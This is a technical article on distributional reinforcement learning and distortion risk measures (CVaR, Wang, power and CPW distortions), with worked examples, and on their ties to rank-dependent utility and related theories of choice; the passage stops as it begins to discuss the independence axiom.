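# Distortion risk measures and rank-dependent objectives in distributional reinforcement learning

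## Return distributions and how agents learn them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole probability distribution of the reward it will collect, rather than only the average, as in older methods. It can then rank its actions by something other than the average, for instance by giving the worst outcomes more weight than their probability. Researchers in finance and machine learning call an average reweighted in this way a distortion risk measure. Decision theorists use essentially the same formula in rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes.

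### Returns, averages and quantiles

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each state and action also has a reward, which may be random, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action.

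The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point on:

$$Z = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 make a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. Run the same policy again from the same state and the return may differ, since the transitions, the rewards and the policy can all involve chance. The return is therefore a random variable. Its expected value, when the agent starts in state x with action a and then follows the policy, is the action value Q(x, a), and it obeys the Bellman equation:

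$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,a)] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q(X',A')]$$

Here X′ and A′ are the next state and next action. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. To look for the best policy, an algorithm replaces A′ with the highest-valued next action.

An agent can also use the equation to learn Q. After observing one step with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(x, a) a little toward r + γQ(x′, a′). The second term of that target is itself an estimate, and a poor one early in training. Updating one estimate from another, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess", is called bootstrapping.

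An average can hide a good deal. Suppose an action has four possible returns:

| Return | Probability | Cumulative probability | Levels t with this quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | up to 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | above 0.1, up to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | above 0.3, up to 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.0 | above 0.7 |

The mean is 7, a return that never occurs. The third column shows the cumulative distribution function F, the probability of a return no higher than the one in that row. The quantile function F⁻¹ maps a level t between 0 and 1 to the smallest return whose cumulative probability is at least t. So F⁻¹(0.05) is −10, and F⁻¹(0.5), the median, is 5.

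The average of the quantile function over all levels is the mean return, which in this example is 0.1 × −10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. If a level is drawn uniformly at random, the quantile at that level is a random sample of the return.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Remove the expectations from the Bellman equation and it becomes a statement about whole distributions:

$$Z(x,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

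The D over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose the four-valued return above is the return from the next state, and γ = 0.9. An action that gives a reward of 2 and always leads to that state has possible returns of −7, 2, 6.5 and 20, with the same probabilities as before. If the action instead ends the episode half the time, the return distribution is a mixture in which the probability of a return of 2 rises to 0.6 and the other three probabilities halve.

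The equation is decades old, and earlier work used it for special purposes such as risk-averse control. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made it the center of a general learning algorithm. They stress that the distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

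Does repeated bootstrapping on this equation reach the right distribution? For a fixed policy it does, provided one measures error suitably. The suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between two quantile functions:

$$W_1(U,V) = \int_0^1 \left|F_U^{-1}(t) - F_V^{-1}(t)\right| dt$$

When two different estimates of the return distributions are updated, discounting shrinks the distance between them by the factor γ. Adding the same independent reward to both cannot increase the distance, and neither can mixing over next states, if distance means the largest distance across all states and actions. Each update therefore reduces this largest distance to at most γ times its previous value. With γ = 0.99, less than 1 percent of it remains after 500 updates. Such an update is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, which here is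 the true return distribution of the policy.

Whether discounting brings two return distributions closer together depends on the distance used to compare them. Total variation, for example, compares only how much probability the distributions place on the same outcomes. If two returns are certain but different, the total variation distance between them is maximal, and it stays maximal however close discounting brings them.

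Convergence is weaker when the agent improves its policy as it learns, always taking the action with the highest mean. The means still converge to the optimal values at the usual rate, but the distributions may not converge. Bellemare and colleagues give a two-state example without discounting, shown here with their small ε set to 0.01. State 1 always leads to state 2, where a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chances. The risky action's mean is therefore higher by 0.01. If the estimate is correct everywhere except that it puts both of the risky action's rewards 0.02 too low, the update picks the safe action and assigns state 1 a certain return of 0. Under the optimal policy, that return is 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chances. The error in Wasserstein distance has grown from 0.02 to 1, although the mean for state 1 is off by only 0.01.

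If the two actions tie exactly, certain tie-breaking rules make the estimate for state 1 alternate forever between a sure 0 and the coin flip. This does no harm to an agent that acts on the mean, but an agent that gives bad outcomes extra weight would be working from a distribution whose risk changes at every update. For this case, Bellemare and colleagues could prove only that, with finitely many actions, the estimates approach the set of distributions that sequences of optimal policies can produce, which is weaker than convergence to a single distribution. They left open whether the oscillation occurs in practice.

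### Three ways to store a distribution

Computers cannot carry out the exact update for long because the number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023, *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*). An algorithm must therefore use a limited family of distributions and map each updated distribution back into that family, a step called projection. Three algorithms from 2017 and 2018 do this in different ways, and nearly all later work on distorted objectives builds on them. All three modify DQN (the deep Q-network), a neural network that learned to play Atari video games by estimating Q from the screen.

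C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns and learns their probabilities. It uses a grid of 51 values from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart, and the network outputs 51 probabilities for each action. An update shrinks the values by the discount factor γ and shifts them by the reward, so they no longer sit on the grid. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the value 2 moves to 2.98, between the grid points 2.8 and 3.2. C51 splits its probability between those two points, giving more to the closer one: 55 percent to 2.8 and 45 percent to 3.2. The network is then trained to predict the resulting probabilities with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The grid's weakness is that someone must choose its range in advance, and any return outside that range counts as a return at the nearest edge.

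C51 does not minimize the Wasserstein distance, despite the convergence result, because an agent sees only samples, and a Wasserstein loss computed from samples generally has its minimum in the wrong place. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem with an algorithm called QR-DQN. QR-DQN reverses C51's design by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns, so the designer does not have to choose a range of returns. For each action the network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N, and their best values are the quantiles at the midpoints of N equal slices of probability.

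Resolution still matters, especially in the tails. With N = 4, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the four-valued return in the table above becomes 0, 5, 5 and 20, which loses the −10. With N = 10, the approximation is exact. Marthe and colleagues show that evaluating a policy over H steps accumulates a Wasserstein error of at most H times the width of the range of returns, divided by 2N. That width can also grow with H, so the bound can grow quadratically with the horizon.

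To find a quantile from samples, QR-DQN uses quantile regression, a method from statistics that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett. Let u be a sampled return minus the current estimate. For level t the loss is

$$\rho_t(u) = \begin{cases} t\,|u| & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-t)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

Each sample above the estimate pushes it up with force t, and each sample below pushes it down with force 1 − t, however far away the sample lies. Try t = 0.25 on the four-valued return, with the estimate at 3. Samples fall below 3 with probability 0.3, so the downward push averages 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and the upward push 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The estimate sinks. At −2 only the −10 lies below, the pushes are 0.075 down and 0.225 up, and the estimate rises. It settles at 0, which is the 0.25 quantile.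 In general the net push is t minus the probability of a sample below the estimate, and for a continuous distribution this is zero exactly where F equals t. (The QR-DQN paper's sentence about over- and underestimation has the two weights the wrong way round. Its formula is correct, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, words the rule properly.)

The agent gets its samples by bootstrapping. QR-DQN takes the N quantile estimates for the best next action, discounts them, adds the reward, and trains every current estimate against every one of these targets. The version that scored best on Atari also smooths the loss near zero, which shifts the estimates slightly away from the true quantiles. For the projection without smoothing, Dabney and colleagues proved that the update and projection together are still a contraction when the policy is fixed. They also ran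 a tabular version with 32 quantiles in a small windy gridworld, following a fixed policy for 10,000 episodes, and the learned distribution approached the one estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the third design, IQN, a network that takes a state and a level t as inputs and outputs the t-quantile of the return for each action. The network passes the level through 64 cosine functions and a small learned layer to produce a vector the same length as its vector of screen features. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and the last layers turn the product into quantiles. Training draws fresh random levels for the current estimate and for the target, then applies the same pairwise loss. Eight levels for each were enough for most of the benefit. The agent estimates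 the mean return by averaging the outputs at 32 levels drawn uniformly at random. Drawing the levels non-uniformly gives a distorted expectation instead.

The IQN paper compares scores over 57 Atari games, as percentages of a human baseline:

| Agent | What it learns | Mean | Median | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | the mean return | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 701% | 178% | 1 |
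| QR-DQN | returns at fixed quantile levels | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | the quantile function, level as input | 1019% | 218% | 5 |

The medians deserve more trust than the means. C51's mean was 1010 percent until the overlong test episodes of a single game, Atlantis, were cut. The methods at the bottom of the table also have less theoretical support than those at the top. Dabney and colleagues, who introduced IQN, leave open whether the convergence guarantee from the Wasserstein analysis extends from a fixed grid of quantiles to IQN, although Rawat writes that it does.

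### Acting on the mean, and the learners of 2025 and 2026

Every agent in that table chooses the action with the highest mean, which is still the common practice. This makes their gains over DQN a little odd, since they ignore the rest of the distribution when they act. Bellemare and colleagues offered several guesses, including that predicting many probabilities may teach the network more about the game than predicting one number, and that a distribution keeps "about to lose" separate from "safe" where an average blurs them. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) called the theoretical motivation "comparatively scarce". IQN's results are some evidence against the first guess as a full explanation. With a single level on each side of the loss, IQN makes no more predictions per update than DQN, but on six games it still reached about three times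 DQN's score late in training.

C51 and its quantile successors are still in use. *Plasticine* (2025), a library for research on networks that lose their ability to learn, describes C51 in its original form, and *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested C51 against two other ways of turning value learning into classification. Most of the newer distributional learners from 2025 and 2026 use flow matching, a technique from image generation that trains a network to turn random noise step by step into samples from a target distribution. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic method. The learner draws a noise value and a bootstrapped return, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to output the displacement from the noise to the return. After training, it samples a return by starting from fresh noise and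 following the learned directions. *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this straight-line method, and *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) applies flows to offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience.

Flow-based methods can still use quantiles. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Distributional Flow Critic, which trains a flow and then compresses it into a quantile network that produces its output in one step, because following the flow at every policy update takes a lot of computation. The survey adds that flow-based return distributions are largely untested in online learning, where the distribution keeps shifting as the agent improves.

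Learning the return distribution may not itself improve these agents' performance. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) trained one flow network on the return distribution and another on the expected return alone, using a set of standard offline tasks. The two learned similar average values, and the distributional one did not perform better. The paper also cites results in which floq, a flow method that is not trained to match the return distribution, outperformed C51 and IQN. Learning the distribution therefore looks increasingly like one of several useful training techniques for agents that act on the mean, but agents that reweight outcomes still need some estimate of the distribution.

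## Distortion functions and what each one does to a return distribution

An agent that has learned the quantile function of each action's return still needs one score per action to choose among them. One such score is the mean, which weights every quantile level equally, and a distortion function changes those weights.

### Weighting the levels, or resampling them

A distortion function h is an increasing map from [0, 1] to [0, 1], with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, that turns each cumulative probability into a new one. The distorted expectation of a return Z is the average of its quantile function under the new probabilities:

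$$D_h(Z) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(t)\, dh(t)$$

The ordinary mean gives the quantile levels between 0.1 and 0.3 a weight of 0.2, while a distortion function h gives them a weight of h(0.3) − h(0.1). Outcomes count for more than their probability where the slope of h is above 1, and for less where it is below 1. A curve that is steep near 0 and flat near 1 therefore makes an agent risk-averse, meaning it values a gamble below its mean. The opposite shape makes it risk-seeking, and h(t) = t gives the mean.

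For a return with finitely many values, the integral is a sum over the outcomes, sorted from worst to best, with each outcome weighted by the rise in h over its share of the cumulative probability. Rank-dependent utility takes its name from this dependence on rank. The return from the previous section is −10, 0, 5 or 20 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Under h(t) = 1 − (1 − t)³, the cumulative probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 become 0.271, 0.657, 0.973 and 1, so the weights are 0.271, 0.386, 0.316 and 0.027. The distorted expectation is −2.71 + 0 + 1.58 + 0.54 = −0.59, compared with a mean of 7.

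An IQN agent can get the same number without computing any weights. Let β be the inverse of h and substitute t = β(u), so that h(t) = u and dh(t) = du:

$$D_h(Z) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(\beta(u))\, du = \mathbb{E}\left[F^{-1}(\beta(U))\right], \quad U \text{ uniform on } [0,1]$$

The agent draws u uniformly, converts it to β(u), reads the quantile at that level from the network, and averages over many draws. A risk-averse β lowers the quantile levels. For example, the inverse of the h above is β(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^(1/3), which maps 0.5 to about 0.21. The network architecture stays the same.

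An agent with a fixed list of N sorted outcomes can use the weights directly, giving the i-th worst outcome a weight of h(i/N) − h((i−1)/N). *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this with five samples. At the strength used there, the Wang distortion described below gives the worst sample 46 percent of the weight and the best 6 percent. If the list is too short, the result can be wrong. The four midpoint quantiles of the example return leave out the −10, so the average over its worst quarter appears to be 0 instead of −4.

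### CVaR, Wang, power and CPW

Dabney and colleagues tested four families of distortion with IQN, and later papers have mostly used the same ones. The table gives each family as a sampler β and as a weighting function h. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Family | Sampler β(u) | Weighting function h(t) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | αu | min(t/α, 1) | risk-averse for α < 1 |
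| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) − η) | risk-averse for η < 0, risk-seeking for η > 0 |
| Power, η < 0 | 1 − (1 − u)^(1/(1−η)) | 1 − (1 − t)^(1−η) | risk-averse |
| Power, η > 0 | u^(1/(1+η)) | t^(1+η) | risk-seeking |
| CPW | w(u) | w⁻¹(t), with no simple formula | neither throughout |

CPW stands for cumulative probability weighting, and its curve comes from prospect theory, a descriptive theory of how people choose:

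$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}}$$

Applied to the example return, the four give these weights:

| Distortion | −10 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Distorted expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 7.00 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Power, η = −2 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.59 |
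| CPW as sampler, η = 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 5.96 |

An agent using CVaR, Wang or power at these settings would choose a sure return of 3 over the gamble, but one using the mean or CPW would choose the gamble.

CVaR gives each quantile level up to α a weight of 1/α and higher levels zero weight, so raising the best outcome from 20 to 2,000 leaves CVaR at −4. To estimate CVaR, the agent samples quantile levels uniformly between 0 and α.

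Many papers define CVaR as the mean of the returns no higher than the α-quantile. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives that definition alongside the weighting function min(t/α, 1). The two agree for continuous returns but not always for discrete ones. In the example, the 0.25-quantile is 0, and the returns no higher than 0 have a total probability of 0.3 and a mean of −3.33. The weighting function counts only enough of the zeros to bring the total probability to 0.25, which gives a mean of −4. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* reserves the name "expected shortfall" for the weighted version and warns that the conditional mean can lack the good properties described below.

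Wang's distortion never ignores any level. Its weight at level t is

$$h'(t) = \exp\left(\eta\,\Phi^{-1}(t) - \eta^2/2\right)$$

With η = −0.75, the weight is 4.3 at the first percentile, 0.75 at the median and 0.13 at the ninety-ninth percentile. The levels above 0.25, which CVaR ignores, still hold 47 percent of the weight. Dabney and colleagues describe the weight Wang leaves on those levels as "vanishingly small", but that fits the far upper end of the distribution, or a much more negative η.

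The power distortion is easiest to understand when η is an integer. With η = −2, the function 1 − (1 − t)³ is the probability that the lowest of three independent draws falls in the worst fraction t of outcomes, so the distorted expectation is the expected lowest return from three independent runs. With η = 2, it is the expected highest return from three runs.

These families differ most on very rare disasters. If the worst outcome has a probability of one in a million, CVaR at 0.25 gives it 4 times its probability, the power distortion with η = −2 gives it 3 times, and Wang with η = −0.75 gives it 31 times. Wang's multiple grows without limit as the outcome becomes rarer. The choice of family therefore strongly affects how an agent treats rare disasters, even among settings that look about equally cautious on ordinary gambles.

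### The normal case

For a normally distributed return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Wang's distortion has a simple closed form. The quantile function is

$$F^{-1}(t) = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(t)$$

Insert the sampler β(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), and Φ⁻¹ cancels Φ:

$$F^{-1}(\beta(u)) = \mu + \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\right) = F^{-1}(u) + \eta\sigma$$

Every quantile moves by the same amount, ησ, and the shape of the distribution stays the same. Since Φ⁻¹(U) is a standard normal variable with mean zero, averaging over u gives

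$$D_h(Z) = \mu + \eta\sigma$$

So η = −0.75 subtracts three quarters of a standard deviation from the mean.

Every other distortion also gives μ plus a constant times σ when returns are normal. For CVaR at 0.25, the constant is −1.27. An agent that faced only normal returns would therefore rank its actions identically under CVaR at 0.25 and under Wang with η = −1.27, and the choice of family would matter only through this constant. The families can rank actions differently when the return distributions differ in shape, as when one action has a long lower tail and another does not.

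The shortcut is unsafe for other distributions. The example return has a standard deviation of 9.54, so μ − 0.75σ would be −0.15, while Wang's actual value is 0.60. The gap can also change a decision. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so μ − 0.75σ is −12.5. An agent using that formula would turn down the ticket even if it were free, although its value under Wang's distortion is 2.1.

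### Properties that follow from the shape of h

The ticket illustrates monotonicity, the requirement that a return at least as high as another in every situation should score at least as high. Every distorted expectation satisfies this, because a return that is never lower has a quantile function that is never lower, and an increasing h gives no quantile a negative weight. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the mean-variance criterion, which combines the mean with a penalty on variance, can get worse even when costs fall in every outcome, because the variance can rise.

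For every h, adding a constant c to the return adds c to the distorted expectation, since the weights sum to 1, and multiplying the return by a positive constant multiplies the distorted expectation by the same constant. Changing the unit of reward therefore does not change how the agent ranks actions, whereas it can under most utility functions.

A negative multiplier is different, since it turns the best outcomes into the worst:

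$$D_h(-Z) = -D_{\tilde h}(Z), \quad \tilde h(t) = 1 - h(1-t)$$

This formula is needed to translate results about costs, the usual subject in finance, into results about returns.

The distorted expectation of a sum of returns generally differs from the sum of their distorted expectations. The two are equal when the returns are comonotonic, meaning that whenever one is higher the other is never lower, because the quantile function of the sum is then the sum of the quantile functions. Shen and colleagues use the example of a return that is 0 or 100 with equal probability. Its median, defined as the lowest value with cumulative probability at least 0.5, is 0. The medians of two independent copies therefore add up to 0, but the median of their sum is 100.

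CVaR at 0.5 also gives each copy a value of 0. For the independent sum, the worst half of outcomes consists of 0 with probability 0.25 and 100 with probability 0.25, so CVaR is 50. If the two copies always match, the sum is 0 or 200 and its CVaR is 0, which equals the sum of the copies' CVaRs. CVaR is higher for the independent sum because combining independent copies reduces the risk.

A risk measure that never treats such combining as harmful can be coherent. Coherence is a set of four axioms: monotonicity, the two rules for constants, and a rule for sums. Finance states the last one for costs and calls it subadditivity. For returns the inequality turns round:

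$$D(X+Y) \ge D(X) + D(Y)$$

Rigter explains the rule as a principle of diversification: pursuing two strategies jointly should count as no riskier than the two considered separately.

A distorted expectation of returns satisfies the rule for all X and Y if and only if h is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, so the weights never rise from worse outcomes to better ones. Queeney and Benosman state the result for costs. CVaR satisfies the rule, as do Wang and power when η is negative. CPW does not, because its weights rise over part of the range.

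Value at risk, the α-quantile that banks have long used, can also rate a sum of returns as riskier than its parts. Its h jumps from 0 to 1 at α, so it puts no weight on outcomes below that quantile. For example, if two independent returns are each −100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0, each has a 0.05-quantile of 0 and looks riskless. At least one loss occurs with probability 0.078, so the 0.05-quantile of the sum is −100. CVaR at 0.05 is −80 for each return and about −103 for the sum, which is better than the −160 total of the separate values.

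An agent can be risk-averse in a weaker sense without being coherent. If h(t) is at least t everywhere, the distorted expectation never exceeds the mean. But the slope of h can still increase somewhere, and then the rule for sums fails for some pair of returns.

### Spectral measures as mixtures of CVaRs

When h is concave, its slope φ(t) = h′(t) gives better outcomes no more weight than worse ones. This φ is called a risk spectrum, and the distorted expectation it defines is a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels.

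A simple mixture is 70 percent of the mean, which is CVaR at level 1, plus 30 percent of CVaR at 0.25. The mean contributes a weight of 0.7 at every level, and CVaR at 0.25 adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the levels below 0.25. The spectrum is therefore 1.9 on the worst quarter and 0.7 elsewhere, and the example return has a value of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3.7. Unlike CVaR at 0.25 alone, this measure responds to improvements in the best outcomes.

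More CVaRs add more steps to the spectrum, and a continuous mixture can produce any smooth decreasing curve. For a smooth φ that falls to zero at t = 1, the density of the mixture at level α is −αφ′(α). The power distortion with η = −2 has φ(t) = 3(1 − t)², so its mixing density is

$$m(\alpha) = 6\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

This density integrates to 1 and peaks at α = 0.5. Averaging the CVaRs of the example return under it gives −0.59 again. The expected worst of three runs is therefore mainly a blend of CVaRs at middle levels, with little weight on the CVaRs of the extreme tail.

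Conversely, a risk measure must be spectral if it is coherent, additive for comonotonic variables and dependent only on the distribution of the outcome, provided that the probability space is atomless. Atomless means that one can divide any event into less likely ones without end. Designers who want these three properties can thus restrict their choice to decreasing spectra. *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) traces the theorem to work by Kusuoka in 2001. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), Acerbi instead arrived at spectral measures by mixing simpler coherent measures. *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) uses the CVaR mixture to set the risk criterion for a portfolio.

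### Conflicting conventions

Papers use the word "distortion" for different functions, so a formula copied from one to another can reverse its meaning. In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues define the distorted expectation by the sampling rule, as the mean of F⁻¹(β(U)), but then equate it with the integral of F⁻¹(t) dβ(t), which should use the inverse of β. For CVaR, β(t) = αt, so dβ(t) is α dt and the integral as written is α times the ordinary mean. For the example return at α = 0.25, this gives 1.75 instead of −4, and an agent using it would rank actions exactly as a risk-neutral agent does. The algorithm follows the sampling rule, so the error does not affect the CVaR agent.

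The paper's rule that concave functions are risk-averse and convex ones risk-seeking has the same ambiguity. It holds for h but must be reversed for β, because the inverse of a concave increasing function is convex.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, distinguish the two functions by applying h to cumulative probabilities and listing the samplers as h⁻¹, although their entry for CPW mistakenly repeats Wang's formula. Shen and colleagues instead place the weights on the quantiles, so the function they call g is h. They use Wang's formula from IQN unchanged, which reverses the effect of the parameter's sign and makes a positive parameter risk-averse. A positive parameter is also risk-averse for Queeney and Benosman, who begin with costs and convert to rewards. Copying "Wang 0.75" from Queeney and Benosman's paper into an IQN agent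 would therefore make the agent risk-seeking.

Other authors distort the probability of exceeding a value, 1 − F, instead of F. A concave function then adds weight to the largest values, which is cautious if the values are costs and optimistic if they are returns. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. Rawat uses β for a different quantity, the density h′(1 − τ) from which the agent draws its levels. That density is correct if h acts on 1 − F.

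Even the convention for the level of CVaR varies. In finance, CVaR at 0.95 usually means the average of the worst 5 percent of losses, which is level 0.05 in the notation used here. Eriksson and colleagues define CVaR with the distortion function min(t/(1 − α), 1), which yields the mean at α = 0, but they write that α = 1 does.

### The reversed CPW curve

The mix-up of h and β affects CPW most. Prospect theory uses the curve w to describe people who overweight unlikely extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Dabney and colleagues set η to 0.71, the value Wu and Gonzalez found to match human subjects best. At that setting w(0.01) = 0.036, so a 1 percent chance counts as 3.6 percent.

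Used as a weighting function, with h = w, the curve overweights both tails, roughly as prospect theory describes, though the theory weights gains and losses separately. The worst 1 percent of outcomes get 3.6 percent of the weight, and the best 1 percent get 4.9 percent. But the IQN agent uses w as its sampler, so it underweights both tails. It draws u uniformly and reads the quantile at w(u), which spreads the lowest 1 percent of its draws over the worst 3.6 percent of outcomes. Those outcomes therefore get only 1 percent of the weight, as do the best 4.9 percent.

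The two uses lead to different choices on the example return:

| Use of w, with η = 0.71 | −10 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Distorted expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting function, h = w | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 7.71 |
| Sampler, β = w | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 5.96 |

The first agent gambles rather than take a sure return of 7, while the second takes the sure return. The weighting function and the sampler differ more for rarer events. If the worst outcome has a probability of one in a million, the weighting function multiplies that probability by about 55, while the sampler divides it by about 280.

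Dabney and colleagues note that CPW with η = 0.71 reduces the impact of the tails. They say the same of another sampler, Norm(3), which averages three uniform draws to get each quantile level and gives the worst 10 percent of outcomes less than half a percent of the weight. An agent with human-like weights would need the inverse of w as its sampler, or w itself as its weighting function, as in Shen and colleagues' definition. On the six Atari games where Dabney and colleagues tested it, their CPW agent scored almost the same as the risk-neutral one. Because that agent gives extreme outcomes less weight, the result does not show how an agent with human-like weights would have played.

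## The same formula in decision theory

Economists arrived at the distorted expectation while trying to correct expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. In that theory, an agent gives each outcome x a utility u(x) and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its undistorted probability. The agent is risk-averse if u is concave, so that each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before.

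### Four theories

Replacing each probability p with a weight w(p) can make an agent overweight unlikely outcomes, but it can also make the agent prefer a gamble to a sure payment that the gamble never exceeds. Under the CPW curve with η = 0.71, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.166. If a gamble has ten equally likely payments of 91, 92 and so on up to 100, the weights add up to 1.66. The agent therefore values the gamble at 158 and prefers it to a sure 100.

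In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, the economist John Quiggin (2022) recalls that he developed rank-dependent utility while trying to correct a 1977 model with this flaw. He fixed it by letting an outcome's rank affect its weight. Suppose someone's income is equally likely to be any amount between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, and they also have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a job paying $1 million. An income of exactly $20,439.72 is about as likely as the million, but Quiggin thought it reasonable to weight the two differently.

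Sort the outcomes from worst to best, and let P_i be the probability of getting x_i or worse. Quiggin's formula, from 1982, is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i)\left[f(P_i) - f(P_{i-1})\right]$$

where f increases from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1, so the weights always sum to 1. This is the distorted expectation with h = f and utilities in place of returns.

Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, developed a theory in which the agent reweights probabilities but values money linearly. EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a page in an online economics handbook, gives his formula for payments between 0 and 1:

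$$V = \int_0^1 f\left(\Pr(Z > x)\right) dx$$

Here f acts on the probability of getting more than x, so the matching distortion function is h(t) = 1 − f(1 − t). An agent that ranks actions by a distorted expectation therefore follows Yaari's theory, with return in place of money.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, puts the utility function back. Let Q_i be the probability of getting x_i or better. Then

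$$\text{REU} = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(Q_i)\left[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\right]$$

The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so the formula starts with that outcome's utility. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p³ and u(x) = x, the example return of −10, 0, 5 or 20 from the earlier sections is worth −10 + 10 × 0.729 + 5 × 0.343 + 15 × 0.027 = −0.59. The power distortion with η = −2 gave the same number, because substituting r(p) = p³ into h(t) = 1 − r(1 − t) gives that distortion, h(t) = 1 − (1 − t)³.

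Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, fits the pattern less well. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weights the two groups with separate curves:

$$V = \sum_{x_i < 0} v(x_i)\left[w^-(P_i) - w^-(P_{i-1})\right] + \sum_{x_i \ge 0} v(x_i)\left[w^+(Q_i) - w^+(Q_{i+1})\right]$$

| Theory | Value of an outcome | Weighting function acts on the probability of | Matching h(t) |
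|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | u(x) | x or worse | f(t) |
| Dual theory | x | more than x | 1 − f(1 − t) |
| REU | u(x) | x or better | 1 − r(1 − t) |
| Cumulative prospect theory | v(x), from a reference point | x or worse for losses, x or better for gains | w⁻(t) for losses, 1 − w⁺(1 − t) for gains |

In the last row, a single h exists only if the two expressions are the same function. They differ if the CPW curve is used for both gains and losses. A coin flip between a gain and a loss then gives each a weight of 0.46, so the weights sum to 0.92 instead of 1. With a linear value function and a reference point of 0, the example return is worth 6.27 under this weighting and 7.71 when the same curve is used as h for all outcomes. The best outcome gets a weight of 0.33 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

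An IQN agent takes the form of REU if it also applies u to each sampled quantile before averaging. This works because an increasing u does not change the order of the outcomes. With u(x) = √(x + 10), an agent that uses only this utility function values the example return the same as a sure 4.63. Adding the cubic distortion lowers this value to −3.28.

### The axiom that changes

What separates these theories from expected utility is the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y. Now let chance decide, with probability α, whether the agent gets the gamble it chose or some third gamble Z. Independence requires the agent to stick with X:

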